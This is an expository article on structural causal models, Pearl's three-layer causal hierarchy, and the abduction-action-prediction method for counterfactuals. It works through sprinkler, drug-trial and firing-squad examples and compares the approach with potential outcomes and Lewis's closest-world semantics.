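# Structural causal models and counterfactual reasoning

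## Three kinds of causal question

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of a system in terms of causes. It lists variables, such as a patient's treatment and recovery, and gives each one a function that determines its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these models to reason about cause and effect, and in particular to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A court faces such a question when it considers whether a worker would have fallen ill without a particular exposure, as does a doctor who wonders whether the drug would have saved a patient who died untreated. Many everyday judgements about harm, blame and discrimination also depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened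 otherwise.

Two simpler kinds of question come before the counterfactual: what we can infer about one fact from another, and what an action would cause. We can distinguish all three using the example of a garden with a sprinkler.

### The sprinkler and the grass

Suppose the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3 on any given day. If it is on, the grass turns green for certain. If it is off, the grass turns green with probability 0.3, perhaps because of rain. Write S for the sprinkler and G for the grass. Then P(G = green | S = off) = 0.3 is a conditional probability, the probability of green grass given that the sprinkler is off. As a frequency, it is the share of sprinkler-off days on which the grass is green. The general definition is P(A | B) = P(A, B) / P(B), where P(A, B) is the probability that A and B both hold. Rearranging it gives the probability of any combination as a product,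 so green grass with the sprinkler off has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The four combinations together make up the joint distribution:

| | Grass green | Grass not green |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sprinkler off | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Conditional probabilities can go from cause to effect or from effect to cause. The grass is green on 51% of days, and on about 59% of those days (0.30/0.51) the sprinkler is on. A passer-by who sees green grass should therefore raise her probability that the sprinkler is on from 30% to 59%, even though green grass does not cause the sprinkler to turn on.

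A graph can record the direction of influence. In a directed acyclic graph, each variable is a point, arrows join some of the points, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The garden example has a single arrow, S → G. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. A Bayesian network combines the graph with a table for each variable, which gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables yields the joint distribution, here P(S, G) = P(S) P(G | S). In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from direct causes to effects, and each table describes a mechanism that someone could change without changing the others.

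### Turning the sprinkler on

An intervention is a change of that kind. If a neighbour turns the sprinkler on, whatever normally controls the sprinkler no longer affects it. To calculate the result, we replace the factor P(S) with one that gives "on" probability 1 and leave P(G | S) unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (1994) writes P(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y when someone deliberately holds X at x, and the ordinary P(y | X = x) for the probability of y when someone only observes that X is x.

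Observing that the sprinkler is on changes no mechanism. It only restricts attention to the 30 days in 100 on which the sprinkler was running anyway, whereas the neighbour could turn it on for all 100. In this garden, seeing that the sprinkler is on and turning it on give the same forecast for the grass, because a running sprinkler makes it green either way. But seeing green grass and painting the grass green give different probabilities for the sprinkler. Seeing green grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 59%, while painting the grass leaves it at 30%, because painting replaces P(G | S) and does not change P(S).

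The forecasts for the grass also differ when the sprinkler and the grass have a common cause. Suppose the gardener waters only on dry days, rain falls on 21% of all days, and only rain or the sprinkler can turn the grass green. The joint distribution of S and G is the same as in the table above. The sprinkler being off is now some evidence of rain, and the grass is green on 30% of the days when it is off, so P(G = green | S = off) = 0.3. If the neighbour permanently disables the sprinkler, however, the grass is green only when it rains, on 21% of days, so P(G = green | do(S = off)) = 0.21.

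A gap like this can reverse the verdict on a drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they withheld it from everyone. Survival is higher among patients who take the drug because most of them had a good chance of surviving anyway.

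The joint distribution alone does not determine the effect of an intervention. The garden's four numbers factor as P(S) P(G | S), but they factor equally well as P(G) P(S | G), with P(G = green) = 0.51 and P(S = on | G = green) = 0.59. If the first product is causal, the neighbour's turning the sprinkler on replaces P(S), and the predicted probability of green grass is 1. If the second is causal, as if the colour of the grass controlled the sprinkler, the same action replaces P(S | G), and the predicted probability is 0.51. More days of observation would make the four numbers more precise but would not show which factor to replace. That requires other information, such as an experiment or knowledge of how sprinklers work.

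The difference between seeing and doing is obvious for sprinklers but much less so for equations. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) recounts a 1992 dispute over what the coefficient *a* means in an economist's equation y = *a*x + error. The economist Arthur Goldberger held that *a*x was the expected value of y "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it could not be, because *a*x differs from the average of y among cases where x has that value. In Pearl's account, both were right, but Goldberger was talking about doing and Wermuth about seeing, and they had no shared notation to show the difference.

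### What would have happened

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which together make up the causal hierarchy:

| Layer | Activity | A question about the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | The grass is green. How likely is it that the sprinkler is on? |
| Intervention | Doing | If someone turns the sprinkler off, how likely is green grass? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | The sprinkler was on and the grass is green. Would it have been green with the sprinkler off? |

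The questions in the last two rows sound alike. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip correctly; you say heads, and lose. As a policy, it makes no difference which side you call, so the effect of the intervention "say heads" compared with "say tails" is zero. But on this occasion the coin came down tails, so saying tails would have won you $10,000. The counterfactual question changes your call but keeps the way the coin actually fell.

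The answer to the garden question is likewise the probability P(G_{S=off} = green | S = on, G = green), where G_{S=off} is the state the grass would have been in had someone set the sprinkler to off. The expression combines facts from the actual day, to the right of the bar, with an outcome from an imagined version of that day, to the left.

The network's entry for green grass with the sprinkler off is 0.3, but that is an average over many days and may not be the right answer for today. Today's weather would presumably have been the same with the sprinkler off. If the gardener waters only on dry days, then today was dry and the grass would not have turned green. If a timer runs the sprinkler whatever the weather, and rain falls on 30% of days, then rain was as likely today as on any other day and 0.3 is the right answer. The tables P(S) and P(G | S) are identical for the two gardens, and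 they contain no information about which facts about today would have stayed the same with the sprinkler off.

With these numbers, the garden with the careful gardener needs a different network, one that includes rain as a cause of both the sprinkler and the grass. If nothing influences both, the answer has to be 0.3, because grass under a running sprinkler is green whatever the weather, so its colour today is no evidence of rain. This reasoning assumes that the sprinkler never fails. If it sometimes does, even a correct network might not determine the answer.

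*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) shows this with two guests and a party. Ann's attendance influences Bob's. Bob goes with probability 0.9 when Ann goes, and stays away with probability 0.9 when she stays away. Neither of them came tonight, and the counterfactual question is whether Bob would have been there if Ann had.

Suppose Bob misses a party Ann attends only when he is ill or has a paper to finish. Balke and Pearl then put the probability that he would have come tonight if Ann had at 90%, which treats his absence tonight as no evidence about whether he was free to come. Now suppose instead that he misses her parties because, one time in ten, he is angry with her and does the opposite of whatever she does. Ann did not come tonight, so an angry Bob would have come. He stayed away, so he was not angry, and the probability that he would have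 followed her is 100%.

Both accounts fit the graph Ann → Bob and its tables. They also agree about interventions. If a friend dragged Ann to a party on a randomly chosen evening, Bob would turn up with probability 0.9 on either account. They differ about what causes the exceptions. A causal Bayesian network includes only the rate of exceptions, 10%, but a counterfactual depends on their source, such as an illness or a bad mood, because that source would still have been present in the imagined evening. A structural causal model includes each source as an explicit background factor, with the same value in the actual case and the imagined one.

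### Where the ideas came from

These ideas developed in separate fields. In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1923, translated into English by Dabrowska and Speed in 1990), the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman assigned to every plot in a crop trial the yield it would give under each variety of seed, although a farmer can observe only one yield per plot. He already faced the difficulty with counterfactuals, because the error of his comparison depended on how the yields of two varieties on the same plot correlate, which no trial can estimate directly. Donald Rubin extended these "potential outcomes" to non-experimental studies in 1974. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what would happen to consumption if a government adjusted its spending to hold national income constant, and he answered by changing the equation for income and leaving the others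 as they were. Wold and Strotz, in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (1960), sought a causal interpretation of systems whose variables depend on one another, and Pearl credits them with turning Haavelmo's change into the "wiping out" of a whole equation. In 1993 Pearl, and separately Peter Spirtes and his colleagues, applied the operation to graphs, where it deletes the arrows into the variable that someone sets. James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, also build on Haavelmo's work, but they propose their own framework as an alternative to Pearl's rules for calculating with do, which they consider too limited for many economic models. Balke and Pearl extended the approach to counterfactuals in 1994 by joining a network for the actual world to a network for the imagined one through shared background factors. A year later, in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis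 in Structural Models*, they presented the underlying models as a nonlinear generalization of the economists' simultaneous equations. In his book *Causality* (2000), Pearl then based interventions, potential outcomes and counterfactuals on a single definition, that of the structural causal model.

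## What a structural causal model is and how it answers a counterfactual

Pearl's definition has four parts, which he writes together as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of exogenous variables, background factors whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines.
- F is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable. The function f_i takes the values of V_i's parents, pa_i, and of some exogenous variables, u_i, and returns a value for V_i.
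- P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

Each function has the form v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i). An arrow replaces the usual equals sign because changing a parent can change V_i, but setting V_i directly does not change its parents.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which someone rolls two dice and an observer sees only their sum and difference. The dice, U_1 and U_2, are exogenous, and each number from 1 to 6 has probability 1/6. The endogenous variables are the sum, X ← U_1 + U_2, and the difference, Y ← U_1 − U_2. Nothing is random once the dice have landed. A complete setting of the exogenous variables, such as a pair of ones, is called a unit and written u. A unit is one roll in this game, usually a patient in a medical study, and a day in the garden example.

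Because a unit determines the values of all the other variables, we can find the probability of any event by adding up the probabilities of the units in which it occurs. Six of the 36 equally likely rolls are doubles, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. The only roll with a sum of 2 is a pair of ones, which is a double, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. This method assumes that the model is acyclic, so that we can compute each variable after its parents.

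A variable is exogenous when the model leaves out its causes. Which variables are exogenous depends on who is building the model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patient's DNA, which affects how well a drug works. A physician who has no access to the DNA treats it as exogenous, while another physician may have the sequence and prescribe accordingly. They hold that neither choice is the "right" one.

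### Changing one mechanism

An intervention turns the model M into a submodel, M_x. To build it, we delete the function for X and put the constant x in its place:

F_x = {f_i : V_i ∉ X} ∪ {X ← x}

(X may also be a set of variables, each of which gets its own constant.) The other functions, the exogenous variables and their probabilities stay the same. This is the do-operation from the sprinkler network, applied to functions instead of tables. Solving the submodel for a particular unit u gives the potential response, Y_x(u), which is the value Y would take for that roll, patient or day if someone set X to x.

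Suppose the player in the dice game reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. This changes the function for X to X ← 2 but leaves the function for Y unchanged. So Y_{X=2}(u) equals Y(u) for every roll, and P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6. If we instead learned that the true sum was 2, we would know that the difference was 0.

All three layers of the causal hierarchy use the same kind of addition:

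| Layer | Probability | Add up P(u) over the units for which |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(Y = y) | Y(u) = y |
| Intervention | P(Y_x = y), also written P(Y = y \| do(X = x)) | Y_x(u) = y |
| Counterfactual | P(Y_x = y, Z_w = z) | Y_x(u) = y and Z_w(u) = z |

In the last row, Y_x and Z_w come from different submodels but share the same u. A counterfactual probability is the share of units that behave one way under one set of mechanisms and another way under a different set. Pearl also uses this analysis in *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals* (2013) to sharpen the definitions of action, causal effect and exogeneity.

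A model is Markovian if the exogenous variables in each function are independent of those in every other function. In the wider class of semi-Markovian models, two functions may share an exogenous variable, or their exogenous variables may be correlated. The dice game is not Markovian because both dice enter both functions, so the sum and the difference carry information about each other although neither affects the other. In a Markovian model, observational data and the graph are always enough to calculate the effect of an intervention by replacing factors, as in the sprinkler example. When functions share an exogenous variable, the data and graph are only sometimes enough, depending on where that variable enters the graph.

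### What the model adds to a causal Bayesian network

A structural causal model adds a shared background to the graph and tables of a causal Bayesian network. The background consists of the factors that stay the same in every world we compare, while the other variables can differ between worlds. For example, today's weather is part of the background, but the sprinkler and the grass may have one state in the actual garden and another in the imagined one.

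Counterfactual reasoning also needs notation that marks which world a variable belongs to. In P(Y, Z | do(X = x)), the intervention applies to the whole expression, so Y and Z are both outcomes in the world where X is x. This notation can't describe a patient who died untreated and would have survived with treatment, because Y would have to be both 0 and 1. Subscripts remove the contradiction by writing the actual outcome as Y = 0 and the imagined one as Y_{X=1} = 1. Subscripts can also be nested. If X affects Y partly through a third variable M, then Y_{x, M_{x'}} is the value Y would take if X were x but M kept the value it would have had under x'. Researchers use such expressions to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

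The last addition is determinism. In the party example, a function must determine whether Bob attends on a particular evening, so every exception to his usual behaviour must come from an exogenous variable. Let A equal 1 if Ann attends and 0 if she doesn't, and define B the same way for Bob. In the version with illness and unfinished papers, two independent factors each have probability 0.1: I keeps Bob from a party that Ann attends, and J brings him to a party that she misses. The function is B ← A(1 − I) + (1 − A)J. In the version with the quarrel, the only factor is Bob's anger, which has probability 0.1. His function is B ← A when he is calm and B ← 1 − A when he is angry.

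Both functions produce the same table, but they give the two different probabilities we found earlier, 0.9 and 1, that Bob would have joined Ann tonight. Because the functions are deterministic, whoever builds the model must decide where the exceptions come from. People seldom know a mechanism in that much detail, and some statisticians object to assuming that the deterministic responses exist at all.

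### The sprinkler in three steps

We can now give the garden equations. Rain, R, is exogenous and has probability 0.3. The endogenous variables are the sprinkler and the grass:

- S ← on if it does not rain, and off if it does
- G ← green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and not green otherwise

The gardener now waters on every dry day, so the sprinkler runs 70% of the time, compared with 30% in the simple network we started with, and the grass is always green. There are only two units:

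| Unit | Probability | Sprinkler | Grass | Grass if someone sets the sprinkler to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | Off | Green | Green |
| No rain | 0.7 | On | Green | Not green |

The sprinkler was on today and the grass is green. To find out whether it would have been green with the sprinkler off, we go through three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction:

1. *Update the background on the evidence.* The sprinkler runs only on dry days, so the probability of rain falls from 0.3 to 0. The green grass adds nothing, because in this garden it is green every day.
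2. *Intervene.* Replace the sprinkler's function with S ← off and keep the function for the grass.
3. *Predict.* Solve the changed model using the updated background. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass is not green.

Writing e for the evidence, the general formula is

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · 1[Y_x(u) = y],

where the last factor is 1 if the unit's response is y and 0 if it is not. For the garden, the sum is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.

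Without the update, we get P(G = green | do(S = off)) = 0.3, which is the right forecast for a day we know nothing about. This is an average over two kinds of days. With the sprinkler off, the grass would certainly have been green on the 30% of days when the sprinkler was off anyway, and certainly not green on the other 70%. If we instead observe that the sprinkler is off, we get P(G = green | S = off) = 1, because the sprinkler is off only when it rains.

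The update has to come before the intervention. The evidence concerns the actual day, when the gardener's rule was in force, and a running sprinkler indicates dry weather only because of that rule. In the submodel with S ← off, the sprinkler cannot be running, so there would be nothing to condition on. The intervention then turns the sprinkler off without changing the weather. The three steps exclude the backtracking reading, on which the sprinkler would only have been off if it had been raining, because that reading changes the background.

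Sometimes the evidence leaves the answer to a counterfactual uncertain. Suppose that on one day in ten, whatever the weather, a neighbour's hose also waters the lawn, and that this alone would make the grass green. We can infer from the running sprinkler that the weather was dry, but we learn nothing about the hose, because the sprinkler would have made the grass green with or without it. The probability that the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off is therefore 0.1.

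Since rain enters both functions, the original model is semi-Markovian. We could make it Markovian by treating rain as an endogenous variable with its own background cause, R ← U_R. All the answers about the sprinkler would stay the same, but the model would also cover interventions on the rain.

### A population of patients

With only two units, we can see the answer without much calculation. The hypothetical drug trial of Bareinboim and colleagues, in which treated patients survived more often although the drug lowered survival overall, takes more work. Its model has four independent exogenous variables, each either 0 or 1. U_r = 1 means that the patient has a natural resistance to the disease, with probability 0.25. The other three, U_z, U_x and U_y, stand for unexplained variation and equal 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The functions are:

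- Hypertension: Z ← 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Treatment: X ← Z if U_x = 1, and 1 − Z if U_x = 0. Doctors treat patients with hypertension and leave the others untreated, except that one time in ten they do the reverse.
- Survival: a treated patient survives exactly when U_r = 1. An untreated patient survives exactly when U_r and U_y are equal.

Four variables with two values each give 16 background settings. Because hypertension affects survival only through treatment, we can add together pairs of settings that differ only in ways that no longer matter, which leaves eight rows:

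| Resistant | Treated | U_y | Probability | Actual outcome | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.0225 | Dies | Dies | Survives |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.0525 | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| No | No | 0 | 0.2025 | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| No | No | 1 | 0.4725 | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.0645 | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.1505 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
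| Yes | No | 0 | 0.0105 | Dies | Survives | Dies |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.0245 | Survives | Survives | Survives |

For the association layer, we compare the actual outcomes of treated and untreated patients. The treated rows add up to 0.29, and survivors account for 0.215 of that, so the survival rate among treated patients is 0.74. The untreated rows add up to 0.71, and survivors account for 0.227, so the rate among untreated patients is 0.32.

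For the intervention layer, we ignore what the doctors did and use the last two columns for the whole population. If everyone took the drug, only the resistant patients, 0.25 of the total, would survive. If nobody took it, the surviving fraction would be 0.0225 + 0.2025 + 0.1505 + 0.0245 = 0.40.

A counterfactual uses the actual outcome and one of the last two columns together. Patients who went untreated and died make up 0.4725 + 0.0105 = 0.483 of the population. Only those in the smaller group would have survived with the drug, so

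P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.0105 / 0.483 = 0.0217.

Among the untreated patients who survived, the proportion who would also have survived with the drug is 0.0245 / 0.227 = 0.1079, so roughly nine in ten of them would have died if they had received it.

The three steps explain why these numbers are so far below 0.25. A patient survives treatment only if she is resistant, so we need the probability of resistance given the evidence. It starts at 25% and falls to 4.9% when we learn that her doctor did not treat her, because doctors usually treat resistant patients, most of whom have hypertension. Her death lowers it further, to 2.2%, whereas survival would have raised it to 10.8%.

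The update also makes the background factors dependent. U_r and U_y are independent in the population, but they always differ among the untreated patients who died, because an untreated patient with equal values survives. We therefore have to use their joint distribution in the later steps. If we updated each factor separately and then treated them as independent, we would calculate that about 4% of these patients would have survived without treatment, although all of them were untreated and died.

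Bareinboim and colleagues conclude from the two counterfactual figures that the doctors chose well, even though giving the drug to everyone would have been a catastrophe. The other rows support this. Under the doctors' actual practice, 44% of patients survived, more than if everyone or nobody had received the drug. Of the patients they treated, 74% survived, compared with about 60% who would have survived without the drug. Treating exactly the resistant patients would have been slightly better, with 47.5% surviving.

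All of this depends on the functions being right. Nobody could check the 0.0217 by collecting a sample, because nobody can observe how a patient who died untreated would have done on the drug.

### Rules that hold in every model

However complicated the functions are, potential responses obey certain general rules. David Galles and Pearl proposed three of them in the late 1990s:

- **Effectiveness:** X_{xw}(u) = x. If someone sets X to x, its value is x, whatever else they set at the same time.
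- **Composition:** if W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_{xw}(u) = y. Setting W to the value it would have had anyway makes no difference to Y.
- **Reversibility:** if Y_{xw}(u) = y and W_{xy}(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. If setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y equals y when we set neither of them.

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) notes that composition also has a counterpart in the logic of everyday defaults, called cautious monotonicity. If we would normally infer both W and Y from a premise, we should still infer Y after adding W to that premise.

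Composition implies consistency, a rule that researchers use constantly to link potential responses to observed data. It states that if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u). Suppose that, without any intervention, X has the value x and Y has the value y for unit u. By composition, setting X to the value it already has leaves Y at y, so Y_x(u) = y = Y(u). For example, on a rainy day in the garden, switching off a sprinkler that is already off does not change the grass.

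Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, concluded that consistency is an assumption that rules out side effects of the treatment on the outcome. Pearl replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration even when different versions of a treatment have side effects. He is right about what happens inside a model, but the theorem cannot guarantee that the model matches the real treatment. Suppose a tablet works better after a meal, and X records only whether a patient took it. "Set X to 1" then covers two different actions, taking the tablet after a meal and taking it without one, and the model's Y_{X=1} may not match what a doctor's prescription would bring about.

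Reversibility matters mainly for systems with feedback, such as supply and demand, or populations of wolves and rabbits. Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives a small example in which X and Y can each be −1, 0 or 1, with X ← Y and Y ← −X. The only solution is for both to be 0. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 0, and setting Y to 0 makes X equal 0, so by reversibility Y is 0 when nobody intervenes. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal −1, but setting Y to −1 makes X equal −1 rather than 1, so X = 1 and Y = −1 is not a solution.

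The rule requires Y and W to be different variables, a restriction that both early papers left out and that Halpern pointed out in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011). If they were the same, effectiveness would make both conditions true for every value y, and the rule would imply that Y has all its possible values at once.

In acyclic models, reversibility follows from composition, so we don't need to assume it separately. Halpern proved that effectiveness, composition and a condition excluding loops, together with ordinary logic and the requirement that each variable has exactly one value, form a sound and complete system for these models. Soundness means that everything we can derive from the axioms is true in every acyclic model. Completeness means that we can derive every statement about potential responses that is expressible in Halpern's formal language and true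 in all acyclic models. If we allow loops but still require a unique solution after every intervention, reversibility replaces the condition excluding loops.

Some systems of equations have several solutions or none. With X ← Y and Y ← X, where each variable is 0 or 1, both could be 0 or both could be 1, so Y has no unique value. For such models Halpern uses a richer language that distinguishes what holds in some solution from what holds in all of them. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) covers laws that allow several outcomes from the same causes. It shows that composition then survives in a weak form, but even a weak form of reversibility can fail.

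### Potential outcomes

The notation Y_x(u) comes from the potential-outcomes framework of Neyman and Rubin, in which the responses are primitive and researchers need no functions to explain where they came from. In a structural model, we derive the responses by solving the submodels. We can then calculate the average causal effect, E(Y_{X=1}) − E(Y_{X=0}), which some statisticians take as the definition of a causal effect.

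Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how close the two approaches are. Patients choose between a human doctor and an AI physician that cannot explain its decisions. The background has eight possible values, one for each combination of a patient's preference and the way she would respond to the two kinds of care. Out of every 160 patients:

| Response | Would choose the human | Would choose the AI |
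|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 4 | 1 |
| Survives only with the AI | 4 | 1 |
| Survives only with the human | 2 | 11 |
| Survives either way | 30 | 107 |

A researcher who uses potential outcomes could begin with this table, since it is the joint distribution of the treatment and the two responses. The table becomes a structural model if U is the patient's cell. The function for treatment returns the cell's column, and the function for survival returns the outcome her row gives for the treatment she receives.

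Either way, the calculations are the same. Of the patients who choose the AI, 90% survive, but 98% would survive with the human. Of those who choose the human, 80% survive, but 85% would survive with the AI. If everyone had the AI, 89% would survive, and if everyone had the human, 94% would. The best policy is to give patients the treatment they would not have chosen, and 95% would then survive. An ordinary randomized trial would not reveal this policy, because it averages over patients with different preferences.

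On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl calls the two frameworks logically equivalent. He says that every theorem in one is a theorem in the other and every assumption can be translated, and he attributes the remaining differences to historical tradition. With one treatment and one outcome, any table like the one above can be turned into a model in a single step. With more variables, the responses must also be consistent with one another. If the table included hypertension, it would need entries for survival when someone sets only the treatment, only the hypertension, or both. Some combinations of these entries would violate composition, and no structural model could produce them.

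In practice, the frameworks differ in how researchers state their assumptions. Suppose a researcher has the drug patients' records but doesn't know their resistance. In potential-outcomes notation, she might assume conditional ignorability, which means that treatment is independent of the pair (Y_{X=0}, Y_{X=1}) among patients with the same hypertension status. In the structural model, she doesn't have to assume this separately, because the function for treatment uses only hypertension and U_x, and U_x is independent of the other background factors and enters no other function.

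With this condition she can calculate the effect of treating everyone. All the treated patients with hypertension survive, and so do 1.64% of the treated patients without it. Hypertension affects 23.75% of the population, so the survival rate if everyone had the drug is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, the same answer as before. She still cannot calculate the 0.0217 for untreated patients who died. It depends on how many patients would die without the drug but survive with it, and her records contain only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

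## Which alternative world a counterfactual is about

If we keep a unit's background fixed and replace only the mechanism of the variable in the antecedent (the "if" part), we get exactly one alternative world. Philosophers have proposed other ways of choosing the world, which can give a different result even in simple cases.

Pearl's firing squad is such a case. A court decides whether to order an execution (U). If it does, the captain signals (C), riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies (D). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the functions are C ← U, A ← C, B ← C and D ← max(A, B). Suppose the court gave the order and the prisoner died. Would he have died if rifleman A had not shot? In the structural model, we set A to 0 and keep the court's order, so B still shoots and the prisoner dies. Someone might object that A always obeys the captain, so if A had not shot, there would have been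 no order and the prisoner would be alive.

### The closest world

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which A holds. Stalnaker assumed that there is exactly one such world. Lewis allowed ties, as well as endless series of worlds that are each more similar to ours than the last. In his version, the counterfactual is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. It is also vacuously true if A is impossible.

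*Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) explains how Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about a fair coin that nobody tossed. Stalnaker held that one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" is true, while Lewis held that both are false. In a structural causal model, one of the two claims is true for any particular unit, as Stalnaker held, because the exogenous variables determine how the coin would have landed. If we don't know the unit, each claim has probability one half.

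On either version, adding a condition to the antecedent can reverse the answer. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes Lewis's example of a party that would have been lively if Otto had come, dreary if Otto and Anna had come, and lively if Otto, Anna and Waldo had come. All three claims can be true because each antecedent has a different closest world.

The difficulty is to say what makes one world closer than another. Suppose that in the garden today was dry, the sprinkler was on and the grass is green. A world in which the sprinkler is off but the grass turns green anyway, by some fluke, looks more like ours than a world in which it doesn't. Yet we would not conclude that the grass would have been green without the sprinkler. In 1979 Lewis replaced overall resemblance with a ranking of departures from the actual world, in roughly this order of importance:

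1. Avoid large violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Do not insist on keeping later facts the same.

The closest sprinkler-off world matches ours until just before the sprinkler would have started, when a small violation of the laws of nature, a "miracle", keeps it off. The day is still dry, because different weather would have made the two worlds diverge earlier. The grass is not green, because green grass without the sprinkler would require a second miracle and would only make later facts match ours. The structural model gives the same answer.

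Some critics doubt that anyone can make the ranking precise. Corrêa and de Oliveira quote Michael Morreau, who complains that no one has any real idea how to combine similarities in some respects with differences in others. They also quote Alan Hájek, who argues that a dropped plate has some chance of not falling to the floor, and that this chance has nothing to do with how similar the worlds are. Pearl objects that counterfactuals rest on the mechanisms that produce the worlds, so we don't need an abstract notion of similarity.

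A further objection is that we cannot tell which worlds are close without already knowing the causes. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern describes a forest fire on a day when lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match. If either was enough to start the fire, the forest still burns in the closest world without the match, but if the fire needed both, it doesn't. The lightning, the match and the fire are the same in both cases, so we have to know the mechanism before we can rank the worlds. Lewis could reply that his ranking takes account of the laws of nature, which would distinguish the two cases. But some later versions of the ranking, by Jonathan Schaffer and Dorothy Edgington, define closeness in terms of causal independence, and anyone who adopts them can't define causation in terms of counterfactuals without circularity.

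Ned Hall makes a similar objection to structural models. He accepts that they are useful for representing a counterfactual structure we already understand, but denies that they explain what makes counterfactuals true. The function D ← max(A, B) does seem to summarize what would happen to the prisoner under each combination of shots. An advantage of the structural approach is that we must write these assumptions down, though doing so doesn't show that they are true.

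### Where the two logics agree and differ

The two approaches might support the same inferences even if they differ on what makes a counterfactual true. Galles and Pearl claimed in 1998 that acyclic causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), they also suggested measuring how close a world is to ours by the number of local interventions needed to reach it, with fewer interventions meaning a closer world.

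Counting interventions is not quite enough to reproduce the structural answers. In the firing squad, we can reach a world in which A does not shoot by intervening once on A or once on the captain. The prisoner dies in the first world and lives in the second, so the count alone doesn't determine what would have happened if A had not shot. We also have to require that the intervention be on the variable in the antecedent.

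Halpern found that Galles and Pearl's claim about the logics also needs narrowing. Reversibility holds in all acyclic causal models but fails in some closest-world structures. Suppose three variables are all 0 in the actual world, written (0, 0, 0), and the next closest worlds are (1, 0, 0) and then (1, 1, 1). If the first two variables were 1, the third would be 1, and if the first and third were 1, the second would be 1. Reversibility then implies that setting only the first to 1 would make the second 1. But the closest world with the first at 1 is (1, 0, 0), where the second is 0. The second and third variables here each depend on the other, which is impossible in an acyclic model.

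Halpern proved that if we exclude closest-world structures with this kind of mutual dependence, every acyclic causal model has a matching closest-world structure in which the same statements are true, and every remaining closest-world structure has a matching acyclic causal model. His proof covers a language that doesn't allow "or" in antecedents.

With feedback, the two approaches come apart again, even when the equations always have a unique solution. The following three variables work rather like rock, paper, scissors:

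- X ← 1 if Y = 0 and Z = 1, and 0 otherwise
- Y ← 1 if Z = 0 and X = 1, and 0 otherwise
- Z ← 1 if X = 0 and Y = 1, and 0 otherwise

Without intervention, X, Y and Z are all 0. Setting X to 1 gives (1, 1, 0), setting Y to 1 gives (0, 1, 1), and setting Z to 1 gives (1, 0, 1). No ranking by closeness can produce these answers. X is 1 in both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so (1, 1, 0) must be closer. By the same reasoning, (0, 1, 1) must be closer than (1, 1, 0), and (1, 0, 1) must be closer than (0, 1, 1). Each world would then have to be closer than itself, which is impossible. Jiji Zhang has identified a class of "solution-conservative" causal models in which the principles corresponding to Lewis's axioms do hold.

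The word "or" causes a different disagreement. One example is the claim "if rifleman A or rifleman B had not shot, the prisoner would still have died". The prisoner dies in the closest world where A doesn't shoot, because B still does, and in the closest world where B doesn't shoot, because A still does. The closest world where at least one of them doesn't shoot must be one of these two, so the claim is true on Lewis's account.

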